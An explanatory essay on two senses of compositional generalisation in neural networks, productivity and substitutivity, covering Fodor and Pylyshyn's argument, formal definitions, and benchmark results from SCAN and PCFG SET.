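# Productivity and substitutivity: two senses of compositional generalisation in neural networks

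## What compositional generalisation is and how it is measured

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Someone who has seen yellow apples and green bananas will recognise a green apple the first time they see one, and someone who has just learned an invented verb, "dax", can follow the instruction "dax twice". In machine learning the term applies to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights until their outputs fit a collection of examples. A network may fit its examples by learning the parts and the rules that join them, or by learning something narrower that works on those examples and little else. To find out which, researchers leave certain combinations out of the training examples and then score the network on them.

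A combination can be new because it nests more deeply than anything in training (productivity), or because it puts a different object of the same kind into a familiar structure (substitutivity). A network that handles one may fail at the other.

### The principle of compositionality

The idea comes from the study of language. In *Compositionality*, an introductory handout for semantics students at Stanford, Potts (2025) quotes the standard principle from the linguist Barbara Partee (1995): "The meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of the parts ..." In a sentence, the parts are its words and phrases.

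A finite learner needs compositional generalisation because there are more combinations of words than it could ever encounter. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs yield a billion sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. Nobody has heard more than a small fraction of these, yet people understand new ones without help. They do need help with new words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) points out that a speaker who has never met "lugubrious" will need an explanation of it. The natural explanation for this difference is that speakers already know the words in a new sentence and the rules for combining them, which together determine what it means.

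*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans used to show how to tell whether a speaker works out a sentence's meaning from its words or has memorised it. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), which make a hundred sentences such as Fa and Gb. A speaker could understand them all by learning the twenty words and a rule for combining them, or by memorising a hundred separate meanings, and would behave the same on those sentences either way. To distinguish the two, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence, Fz, and checking whether the speaker also understands Gz and Hz. Tests on neural networks follow much the same plan.

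### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn used these facts about language to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks, which are made of simple units with weighted connections. They defended the older, "classical" view that the mind manipulates structured symbols, roughly as a computer does.

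Fodor and Pylyshyn's case rests partly on productivity, by which they meant an unbounded capacity to understand and produce sentences. A finite system can have this capacity only if it repeatedly builds complex expressions out of simpler ones. A classical machine keeps its program separate from its memory, so an engineer can add memory and the same program will handle longer inputs. Adding units to a network, however, changes its connections and therefore what it computes. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network cannot have an expandable memory, and so cannot be productive.

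The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already rejected the premise. They argued that people struggle with even moderate nesting, citing the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" as evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this construction puts a heavy load on memory, whereas the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built also nests clauses within clauses and is easy to follow. But they were willing to leave the matter open because they thought they had an argument that needed no assumption about infinity.

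That argument starts from systematicity. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book might well understand only one of them, since any entry can be memorised without the others. If sentences have parts, we would expect speakers to understand both, because the two sentences combine the same parts by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the weights in a connectionist network reflect how often things have occurred together, and that the structure of a representation plays no role in selecting the output. On this account, a network might acquire both abilities, but nothing in its architecture ensures that one comes with the other. They held that a network that did behave systematically would merely be implementing a classical symbol system.

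This last concession creates a problem for the argument. Russin and colleagues report David Chalmers's reply that if basic features of networks rule out systematicity, they must also rule it out for a symbol system that runs on a network, which is absurd. Robert Hadley objected that a classical machine can also be programmed to behave unsystematically, so no one can demand that an architecture guarantee systematicity. Human systematicity is also imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" but may not understand "within a watch".

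The argument, then, seems too strong as a proof that networks cannot be compositional. It still leaves open the empirical question of whether networks that learn from examples extend what they have learned to new combinations. Even if they do, that would not settle how. Baroni (2019) notes in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* that a system can handle new expressions by their similarity to old ones, without any systematic rule.

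### A worked example

Partee's principle excludes very little until someone specifies the parts and the rules. For example, a scheme that treats every sentence as a single part with its own meaning trivially satisfies it. Many researchers therefore test networks on artificial languages whose rules they wrote themselves. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) give a further reason in *Compositionality decomposed*. A network trained on ordinary text may fail only because the data gave it no reason to learn the rules, and it may succeed by using shortcuts.

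Their own language, PCFG SET, consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. Its functions include `reverse`, which writes a string backwards; `repeat`, which writes it twice; `echo`, which adds a second copy of the last letter; and `swap`, which exchanges the first and last letters. In the instruction `repeat reverse A B`, the innermost function applies first, so the tree below reads from the bottom up, with the result of each step on the right.

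```
repeat             B A B A
   |
reverse            B A
   |
  A B              A B
```

The composition depth is the number of nested steps needed to compute the output, which is two here. Depth differs from length. `repeat A B C` also has four words, but a single step produces its output, `A B C A B C`.

A role is a position in such a structure, and a filler is the object that occupies it. The roles in this instruction are outer function, inner function and string, and their fillers are `repeat`, `reverse` and `A B` respectively. Objects that can fill the same role belong to the same type. `echo` has the same type as `reverse` because it can replace `reverse` anywhere, while the string `A B` cannot and so has a different type.

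We can make a different instruction from `repeat reverse A B` in two ways. One is to wrap another function around the whole instruction. For example, `echo repeat reverse A B` has depth three and gives `B A B A A`. The other is to keep the structure and change what fills a position. For example, `repeat reverse C D` gives `D C D C`, and `repeat echo A B` gives `A B B A B B`, both still at depth two. Whether any of these instructions is new to the network depends on the training set. If the network trained on plenty of instructions with three nested functions, the longer one doesn't test whether it generalises to greater depth.

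`reverse` and `swap` have the same effect on strings of two or three letters. They differ only on longer strings, such as `A B C D`, which `reverse` turns into `D C B A` and `swap` turns into `D B C A`. A correct answer on `A B` is therefore no evidence that a network has distinguished the two functions.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; `repeat reverse A B` is four tokens. For each token the network has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Training sets these numbers along with the network's other weights. The transformer that Hupkes and colleagues trained used embeddings of 512 numbers.

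The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, or vector, for every position in the input and updates it in two stages. Attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The designer chooses the number of layers before training. Hupkes and colleagues used six to read the instruction (the encoder) and six more to write the answer token by token (the decoder).

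Attention works by matching. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information the position needs, the key what information it has to offer, and the value the content that it will pass on. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols,

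Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query or key vector, and softmax is the function that turns the matches into weights. In this way the position of `reverse` can take in information about `A` and `B` in one step, however far away they stand. Training alone determines which positions draw on which.

That formula does not depend on word order. A transformer therefore adds a position encoding, a vector that marks the token's position, to each embedding. Without it, `repeat reverse A B` and `repeat reverse B A` would be the same unordered collection of tokens, although their correct outputs are `B A B A` and `A B A B`.

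None of these components is a rule or a tree. Russin and colleagues remark that transformers have no more built-in sensitivity to constituent structure than the networks of the 1980s, so if a transformer treats `reverse A B` as a unit inside a larger instruction, it has learned to do so from its training examples.

### Scoring the output

The strictest common score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test examples for which the network's entire output is correct. If the correct answer is `B A B A A` and the network writes `B A B A`, the example counts as wrong.

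The F1 score gives partial credit. It combines precision (P), the share of the items in the output that belong there, with recall (R), the share of the items in the correct answer that the output contains:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the example above, all four letters in the output belong, so precision is 1. The output has four of the five required letters, so recall is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.89. That score is far too high for this task, since the network has left out an entire function. Worse, if letters are counted without regard to order, `A A A B B` gets a perfect F1. F1 suits answers that are sets, such as labels for a picture, where order does not matter. Exact match is better for strings, although it gives a near miss the same score as gibberish.

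### Dividing the examples

Every score depends on which examples the network was trained on. Researchers usually split the examples at random, training the network on most of them and testing it on the rest. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), researchers in language processing tested generalisation this way for decades, until several studies showed that models with near-perfect scores on random splits could fail drastically on other tests.

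A test example can be absent from the training set and still differ little from the examples in it. Baroni describes a random split of a small language of movement commands. The test command "look around left twice and jump right twice" does not occur in the training set, but both of its halves do, alone and joined to other commands. A network can do fairly well on such a test by combining pieces it has already seen.

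A compositional split puts every part in the training set and reserves some combinations for the test. With the string language, one might reserve every instruction in which `repeat` stands directly before `reverse`, while leaving many others that contain `repeat` or `reverse` in the training set. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with questions about films. The network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". Each name, verb and question pattern occurs equally often in both sets, and only the pairings differ.

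Keysers and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds, and they compute how far the training and test sets diverge in each. If an item makes up a share p of the training set and q of the test set, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α),

with the sum running over all items. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5, which treats the two sets evenly. For compounds it is 0.1, so that what counts is chiefly whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less how often. A good test keeps the atom divergence close to zero (at most 0.02) and makes the compound divergence as large as possible.

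They applied this to 239,357 generated questions, which a network had to translate into database queries. Training sets had about 96,000 examples under either kind of split. A transformer reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on a random split, but 17.9 per cent on the splits with maximum compound divergence. An older kind of network, which reads its input one token at a time, fell from 97.4 per cent to 14.9 per cent. Accuracy dropped steadily as compound divergence rose, and the typical mistake was to leave something out. For example, when asked about a "female Spanish film producer", the best system dropped "female". These networks were small by present standards and had no training beyond the task itself, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the two splits still matters, because neither the amount of training data nor the parts available in it can explain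 the gap.

Newer work on images shows that results also depend on how much a held-out combination differs from the training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models to name attributes such as size, shape and colour, and counted an answer as correct only if every attribute was correct. They then varied how many attributes a test picture could share with the most similar training picture. When the test pictures contained attribute values missing from training, no model generalised properly, which is why a fair test uses only parts that appeared in training. When training covered the full combination, almost every model was perfect. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared attributes, even though the amount and variety of training data stayed the same.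 Two studies that both report results on "unseen combinations" can therefore have set tasks of quite different difficulty.

The kind of novelty also matters, and a single divergence figure does not show it. In the hardest splits of Keysers and colleagues, the average training query was 73 to 84 per cent as long as the average test query, so the test examples tended to be bigger as well as differently assembled. A score of 17.9 per cent on such a split does not show how much of the failure came from deeper structures and how much from unfamiliar fillers in familiar structures.

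## The two senses defined, and why one does not imply the other

To tell those two causes of failure apart, a test needs examples that are new in only one way, so each way needs its own definition. The usual starting point is the taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues, who drew five properties from the linguistic and philosophical literature on compositionality and devised a test for each:

- Systematicity: the network recombines known parts and rules in pairings it did not see in training.
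- Productivity: the network handles inputs longer than any it saw in training.
- Substitutivity: the network gives the same output when a synonym replaces a word.
- Localism: the network computes a part in the same way whether the part stands alone or inside something larger.
- Overgeneralisation: the network applies a rule even where the training data contain an exception, like a child who says "goed".

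Hupkes and colleagues point out that these properties differ in kind. Productivity and systematicity concern how people acquire and process language, while substitutivity and localism describe how a particular language maps expressions to meanings, regardless of who uses it. Later researchers kept the word "substitutivity" but used it for an ability of the learner.

### Replacing a word with a synonym

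The original substitutivity test is based on the principle from philosophical logic that replacing part of an expression with a synonym does not change the meaning of the whole. Hupkes and colleagues take this principle from the philosopher Peter Pagin.

This is very nearly the principle of compositionality itself, as Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, show. They write μ(u) for the meaning of an expression u. A language is compositional if, for every rule α that combines expressions, there is an operation r on meanings such that

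μ(α(u₁, …, uₙ)) = r(μ(u₁), …, μ(uₙ)).

If a synonym t₁ replaces u₁, r receives the same inputs and returns the same result, so the whole keeps its meaning. The converse also holds, provided that every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. If replacing parts with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, then the meanings of the parts and the rule that joins them determine that meaning.

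A language without synonyms satisfies substitutivity trivially, because there is nothing to exchange. Hupkes and colleagues therefore added synonyms to PCFG SET by giving some functions a second name. If `flip` were a second name for `reverse`, a network should give the same output for `repeat flip A B` as for `repeat reverse A B`. They measured this with a consistency score, the share of input pairs on which the network gives the same output, whether or not that output is correct.

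The principle faces problems in natural language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "likely" and "probable" mean much the same, yet "Jacques is likely to leave" is good English and "Jacques is probable to leave" arguably is not. Belief reports pose a different problem, because Carla may believe that eye doctors are rich without believing that ophthalmologists are, if she does not know that the terms are synonyms. The replaced words must also form a grammatical unit in the sentence. Peter Geach's sentence "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald" contains the words "Plato was bald" in sequence but does not say that Plato was bald. Replacing those words with "baldness was an attribute of Plato" produces nonsense.

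Edmund Husserl proposed that synonyms always belong to the same semantic category, which would rule out the case of "likely" and "probable". Two expressions share a category if either can replace the other in any meaningful expression without making it meaningless. Members of a category need not be synonyms, since "dog" and "cat" can appear in most of the same places but mean different things. Husserl's category is close to what machine-learning researchers call a type, and the newer sense of substitutivity is about types.

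### Replacing an object with another of its type

That newer sense comes from *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020), in which Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of coloured shapes. They used two of the taxonomy's five properties, productivity and substitutivity, but described substitutivity as generalisation "to objects of the same type as seen in training", without mentioning synonyms or any change in meaning.

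In one example from Klinger and colleagues, a network learns that a red square and an f-pentomino (five adjacent points arranged roughly like the letter f) belong to the same class. It also learns to recognise sequences of red squares. The substitutivity test is whether it can then recognise sequences of f-pentominoes of the same length. In their productivity tests, the objects stay the same and the sequence grows, for example from two squares to three. Klinger and colleagues describe this as greater depth of composition, whereas Hupkes and colleagues describe it in terms of length. Depth is the better measure, since a long instruction may take only one step to compute.

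The new sense of substitutivity covers far more than the old one. `reverse` and `echo` are not synonyms, but they are of the same type, so a network that has learned to handle `repeat reverse A B` should also handle `repeat echo A B`. The correct output changes from `B A B A` to `A B B A B B`, so a network that left its output unchanged would be consistent but wrong.

### The definitions in symbols

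Let F(x) be the correct output for an input x, f(x) the network's output, and d(x) the composition depth of x. A network trained only on inputs with d(x) ≤ k is productive to the extent that f(x) = F(x) when d(x) > k. No finite test covers every depth, so experimenters can establish productivity only up to the greatest depth they test.

For substitutivity, let s be an operation that replaces a filler in the input with another of the same type, and let s′ make the matching change in the output. The requirement is

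f(s(x)) = s′(f(x)).

Making a substitution in the input and then running the network should give the same result as running the network and then making that substitution in the output. For example, the output for `repeat reverse A B` is `B A B A`. If the substitution s replaces `A` with `C` and `B` with `D`, applying s to this output gives `D C D C`, which is the correct output for `repeat reverse C D`.

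Mathematicians call this property equivariance. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) uses equivariance to define compositional generalisation for networks that predict what happens when an agent moves objects in a scene. Synonym substitutivity is the special case, known as invariance, in which s′ changes nothing, so that f(s(x)) = f(x).

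The equation does not by itself require correct answers. A network that ignored every function and copied out the letters would turn `repeat reverse A B` into `A B` and `repeat reverse C D` into `C D`, which satisfies the equation even though both answers are wrong. The equation guarantees a correct answer for s(x) only when the network's answer for x is correct.

An s′ that looks only at the output also does not always exist. `reverse A B` and `swap A B` both give `B A`. Suppose that s replaces `reverse` with `echo`. The first instruction becomes `echo A B`, with the output `A B B`, while the second contains no `reverse` and still gives `B A`. An s′ that sees only `B A` cannot return both outputs. When the filler is a function, s′ therefore has to take the instruction into account, and the requirement is simply that the network gives the right answer to the altered instruction, f(s(x)) =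 F(s(x)).

Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, work out when swapping symbols keeps an example correct. They use a lexicon that assigns each symbol a type and records which symbols correspond, such as the word "yellow" and the colour yellow in a picture. If these types and correspondences alone determine whether an input and an output belong together, then swapping two symbols of the same type, along with their counterparts, always turns a correct example into another correct example, because the swap leaves the types and correspondences unchanged. The letters of the string language meet this condition, but `reverse` and `echo` do not, since the output depends on which of them is present.

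Akyürek and Andreas stress that the exchange must go both ways. If a picture shows one yellow object and one green object, the answer to "How many objects are yellow?" is one. Swapping the two colours in both the picture and the question doesn't change the answer. But if yellow replaces green and nothing replaces yellow, the picture has two yellow objects and the old answer is wrong.

The old and new senses of substitutivity can coincide in a classification task. In the experiment with pentominoes, the red square and the f-pentomino both count as type 1, and the network has to label a sequence as all type 1, all type 2 or mixed. Replacing a red square with an f-pentomino leaves the correct label unchanged, so the two shapes are synonyms for this task and s′ changes nothing. This reconciles the two senses only when the output does not depend on which member of the type is present. In the string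 language the letters reappear in the output, so `A` and `C` are not synonyms. Even in the classification task the usual scores differ, because a network that gives both sequences the same wrong label is consistent but inaccurate.

### How much the network has seen of the new filler

A filler can be new to a position even if it appeared elsewhere in training. If a test uses `repeat echo A B` and `echo` never followed `repeat` in training, the difficulty of the test depends on where else `echo` appeared.

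The easiest case is a filler that the network knows from other structures. If training included `reverse echo A B` and `swap echo A B`, the network has evidence of what `echo` does and of its use inside another function. Only the pairing with `repeat` is new. Robert Hadley also distinguished weak from strong systematicity, as van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004) explain in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*. In weak systematicity, the learner has already seen each word in every grammatical position where the test uses it. In strong systematicity, a word appears in a new position, as when a noun that has only been an object becomes a subject.

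A harder case is a filler that appears in training only in isolation, as in one-step instructions like `echo A B`. Such examples are enough to determine what `echo` does, but they contain no direct evidence that it can combine with other functions. The network has to infer this from its resemblance to functions that do. Hupkes and colleagues included this condition in their synonym test, where the second name of a function appeared only in instructions with no other function. All three of their network designs were less consistent there than when both names were equally common. The f-pentominoes of Klinger and colleagues are a similar case, since they appear in training singly but never in a sequence.

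The last case is a filler that the network has never seen. Whether this is a fair test depends on the filler's role. The correct output for `repeat reverse Q Z` is `Z Q Z Q` even for someone who has never seen either letter, because the functions only move and copy letters, but `repeat blick A B` has no correct output until someone explains what `blick` does. An unseen letter is still harder for a network than for a person, because no training example has shaped its embedding. Zhao and colleagues treat unseen objects as a separate problem and count only new combinations of known objects as compositional generalisation.

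### Two machines that each pass one test

Two simple machines for the string language show that neither ability implies the other. Assume both were built from instructions of depth one and two.

The first machine has a list of what each function does, learned from one-step examples, and a template for each depth that occurred in training. The template for depth two has three slots. The machine applies the function in the second slot to the string in the third, then applies the function in the first slot to the result. The template works with any listed functions, and with any letters because the machine copies letters without identifying them. The machine has no template for applying a third function.

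The second machine works recursively. If the first word of an instruction is a function, the machine evaluates everything after that word and applies the function to the result. If the first word is a letter, it returns the letters unchanged. The machine evaluates the rest of an instruction by the same rule, so the rule works at every depth. However, the machine recognises only four words, `repeat`, `reverse`, `A` and `B`, and stops at any other.

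| Instruction | What is new | Template machine | Recursive machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repeat reverse C D` | the letters | `D C D C` | no answer |
| `repeat echo A B` | the inner function | `A B B A B B` | no answer |
| `repeat reverse repeat reverse A B` | the depth (four) | no answer | `A B A B A B A B` |

The recursive machine's failure does not depend on `echo` being missing from its list. Suppose we add `echo`, but let the machine apply a function only when training contained that function next to the word that follows it. The machine now computes `echo A B` correctly, and it still evaluates instructions of any depth made of familiar pairs. But if `echo` never followed `repeat` in training, it rejects `repeat echo A B`, even though it can compute each function on its own.

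The argument works only if the new fillers are simple. Any depth-three instruction can also be seen as a depth-one instruction with a depth-two instruction in its string slot, such as `echo` applied to `repeat reverse A B`. A learner that accepted every possible filler, including whole instructions, would therefore be productive as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about language: replacing a simple expression with a complex one changes the structure of the whole. A test of substitutivity alone therefore has to keep the depth constant. One of the substitutivity tests by Klinger and colleagues does not do this. They train networks on a square made of four points and then replace each point with a smaller square, which adds a level of nesting.

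Productivity and substitutivity also separate in training data. Akyürek and Andreas generate extra training examples by swapping single symbols, and they note that this never yields an example longer than those already in the training set. Adding more swaps therefore doesn't expose the network to deeper structures.

The machines show that a network can have one ability without the other, but the two may still be related in practice. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks tend to have both or neither.

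### Other names for the same tests

Substitutivity in the newer sense overlaps heavily with systematicity. If a network has learned `repeat` and `echo` from other instructions but has never been trained on them together, `repeat echo A B` tests either one. Hupkes and colleagues test systematicity this way, with pairs of functions that never occur together in training. Substitutivity also covers fillers that the network has learned only in isolation, or not at all, while systematicity includes new combinations of rules that change more than the filler of one position.

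Researchers who train networks to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning use the term lexical generalisation for cases where a known word appears in a known structure, but has not appeared in that structure before. This is also a substitution test. They use the term structural generalisation when the structure itself is new, such as a sentence with deeper nesting.

Papers on networks with built-in equivariance use still other labels. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) uses the broad term "compositional generalization" for combining the verb "jump" with modifiers learned with other verbs. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) evaluates a network that treats verbs as interchangeable, and calls what it tests "systematicity".

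The most confusing label is van der Velde and colleagues' "combinatorial productivity", which means putting many different words into a few simple structures. They contrasted it with "recursive productivity", which produces ever more complex sentences. They called the first kind productivity because it yields so many sentences. "John loves dogs and Mary loves cats" has six content words, and a thousand alternatives for each yield 10¹⁸ sentences. But the structure never gets deeper, so they were actually testing substitutivity.

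The experiment used simple recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and take their previous state as part of the next input. The vocabulary had eight nouns and eight verbs, divided into four groups of two nouns and two verbs each. The networks trained only on sentences whose nouns and verbs all came from the same group, such as "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat", along with longer sentences containing "who". The test sentences mixed the groups, as in "dog sees cat". Every word appeared in a grammatical position it had already occupied in training, so this was a test of weak systematicity.

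At each word, the networks had to predict what kind of word could come next. Van der Velde and colleagues measured the share of the networks' output that went to grammatically impossible words. On training sentences this averaged about 6 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent when a sentence mixed two groups, and to 31 per cent when it mixed four. The errors resembled those made after a string of random words, which suggests that the networks relied mostly on associations between particular words, rather like the recursive machine that accepts only familiar pairs.

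The networks' failure may have been reasonable, since "boy" never appeared with "chases" in the training sentences and nothing else in training gave a particular reason to expect the combination. Van der Velde and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a second simulation with mixed groups in training. The networks learned "boy sees girl", "dog hears cat", "boy follows cat" and "dog loves girl", among others, and still failed on "boy hears girl". They took this as a clear falsification of the idea that simple recurrent networks can handle the productivity of human language. That conclusion was too strong, because Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, found that networks of this kind do show weak systematicity, though to a limited degree.

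Van der Velde and colleagues also discuss a network that comes close to the recursive machine in the table. Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks with special units for retaining information, on a language whose strings consist of n copies of a, m copies of b, m copies of B and n copies of A. These networks could handle arbitrary values of n and m because some units learned to count. But the language had only four symbols, and counting does not help to distinguish "mouse chases cat" from "cat chases mouse". Van der Velde and colleagues inferred that such a network could not handle new combinations of words, though they did not test this.

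### Whether these are the two main senses

Klinger and colleagues describe productivity and substitutivity as "two specific types" of compositional generalisation, without claiming that they are the main two. Philosophers traditionally pair productivity with systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did. Zhao and colleagues define compositional generalisation only in terms of replacing objects. Each of their environments has a fixed number of objects in every scene, so greater depth is not involved.

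Still, there is a good case for the pair. Two of the other three properties in the taxonomy, localism and overgeneralisation, are not about new combinations. The localism test compares a network's answer to a whole instruction with its answer when it must work through the parts one at a time. The overgeneralisation test measures how a network treats exceptions in its training data. Much of the third property, systematicity, falls under substitutivity in the newer sense, which also makes the pair close to the traditional one.

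Productivity and substitutivity both leave out new arrangements of familiar parts that are no deeper than before. PCFG SET also has functions that take two strings, such as `append`, which joins them. Suppose that in training the first string can be an instruction, as in `append reverse A B , C`, but the second is always plain letters. Then `append C , reverse A B` has a new structure, although its depth is still two and every word is familiar from similar instructions. It could count as a substitution only if a whole phrase could be a filler, which would again confuse substitution with depth. Networks do fail on new arrangements of this sort, so a network that passed both tests could still fall short of compositional generalisation.

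## Testing both senses with written instructions: SCAN and PCFG SET

Much of the early evidence on whether trained networks can have one ability without the other comes from two artificial languages, SCAN and PCFG SET. SCAN is older and simpler. The original SCAN results come from networks that are tiny by present standards, but they show how much a score can depend on the details of the test.

### Longer outputs in SCAN

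Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, in which a network translates movement commands into sequences of actions:

```
jump thrice                          JUMP JUMP JUMP
walk left                            LTURN WALK
jump around right                    RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
jump opposite left and walk thrice   LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
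```

The language has 13 words and 6 actions. Its grammar has no recursion, so the set of commands is finite: there are 20,910, none longer than nine words. Lake and Baroni trained many kinds of recurrent network on it. With a random split, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. A network that saw 4 per cent of the commands in training got about 93 per cent right.

They then split the commands by output length. The training set contained all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best network on this split got 20.8 per cent of the test commands right. The network that did best across all their experiments got 13.8 per cent, and nearly all its correct answers were among the shortest in the test.

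The split does not vary composition depth, although the result looks like a failure of productivity. A SCAN command needs at most three nested steps: one to give an action a direction, one to repeat the result, and one to join it to another command. Training includes commands with all three steps, such as "walk left twice and run", which takes only five actions. "Jump around left thrice" has only two steps but is in the test set because it takes 24 actions.

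The split also removes some combinations of words from training. Since "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions too, the training set never pairs "walk around" with "thrice". Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) report in *The Devil is in the Detail* that 80 per cent of the test commands involve combinations missing from training. A low score may therefore come from long outputs, unfamiliar combinations or both.

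### "Jump" and "turn left"

Another of Lake and Baroni's experiments tests substitutivity directly. They trained networks on the single command "jump" and on every command that did not involve jumping, including "walk twice" and "run opposite left". They then tested the networks on all the longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". To make sure that the networks learned the word, Lake and Baroni made "jump" about 10 per cent of the training examples, but the best network still got only 1.2 per cent of the test commands right. When they repeated the experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network got 90.3 per cent right.

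The difference lies mainly in the outputs. A network that never sees "turn left" in a longer command during training still produces the action LTURN in many longer sequences, because "walk left" and "run around left" require it, and so it learns how LTURN combines with other actions. The action JUMP, however, appears in training only as the complete answer to "jump". The input words may also have mattered, since "turn" and "left" occur in other longer commands, such as "turn right twice" and "walk left", while "jump" does not.

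Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors that a network computed for different commands, using a measure that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018), a follow-up on new combinations of familiar words, attributed the failure to this lack of similarity, because the network had no evidence that the new verb behaves like the verbs it had already learned.

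The test is arguably unfair, because nothing in training shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands of this kind rose to 38.3 per cent with eight added commands, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. If the network had learned a general rule for "twice" and "around", a few examples should have been enough to show that the rule applies to "jump". Instead it improved gradually, as though it were learning the uses of "jump" a few at a time.

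The network's success with "turn left" does not show that it had such a rule either. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. For example, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni got a result similar to the one for "jump" in a small translation experiment. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with its French translation, to the training data of an English-French network. The network then translated only one of eight new "daxy" sentences correctly, failing on sentences such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in its training data.

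### More functions in PCFG SET

Since SCAN has no recursion, it cannot test depth beyond three steps. PCFG SET can, because any instruction can be the input to another function. Like `append`, three other functions take two strings: `prepend` joins them in the opposite order, and `remove_first` and `remove_second` each discard one. Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 examples with lengths and depths similar to those of English sentences. They used an alphabet of 520 letters and never repeated a string, so that memorising strings would not help.

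They trained three kinds of network: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a transformer, and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through a stack of local filters. All scores below are averages over three training runs.

For the productivity test, the training set had 81,000 instructions with up to eight functions and the test set had 11,000 with nine or more. The number of functions is not the same as the depth, however. `append repeat A B , reverse C D` has three functions but a depth of only two, because `repeat` and `reverse` work on separate strings. As a result the two sets overlap in depth:

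| | Functions (average) | Depth (average) | Length in words (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 to 8 (4.3) | 1 to 8 (3.9) | 3 to 53 (16.3) |
| Test | 9 to 35 (11.5) | 4 to 17 (8.2) | 14 to 71 (32.9) |

The average test depth is barely above the training maximum, so many test instructions must be no deeper than some training instructions. If a network fails on an instruction with nine functions and a depth of four, it has failed to handle more functions than it saw in training, but not greater depth. The overall score therefore does not measure productivity alone. Accuracy on the new depths is probably lower than the overall score, because all three networks did worse on deeper instructions even at depths included in training.

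The systematicity test by Hupkes and colleagues comes close to substitutivity in the newer sense. They held out four pairs of functions from training, such as `swap` directly before `repeat`, but the networks had seen each function many times in other combinations.

| Exact-match accuracy | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| New pairs of functions | 53% | 56% | 72% |
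| More functions than in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |

The drop on new pairs is surprising, since the random split already requires a network to combine functions and strings in new ways. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks learned frequent pairs of functions as single units. They found supporting cases where a network could compute an instruction like `reverse echo A B C D E` but not `reverse A B C D E E`, which is what remains after applying `echo`. No string in training had more than five letters. A network that applied `echo` and then `reverse` would have to reverse six letters in both cases.

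### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Accuracy can fall on longer instructions even if a network performs each step as well as before, because it has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 98 per cent per step, it gets all eight steps right 85 per cent of the time, and all sixteen 72 per cent of the time. The table alone therefore does not show that more functions are harder for these networks than new pairs, or even that the networks cannot extend what they have learned.

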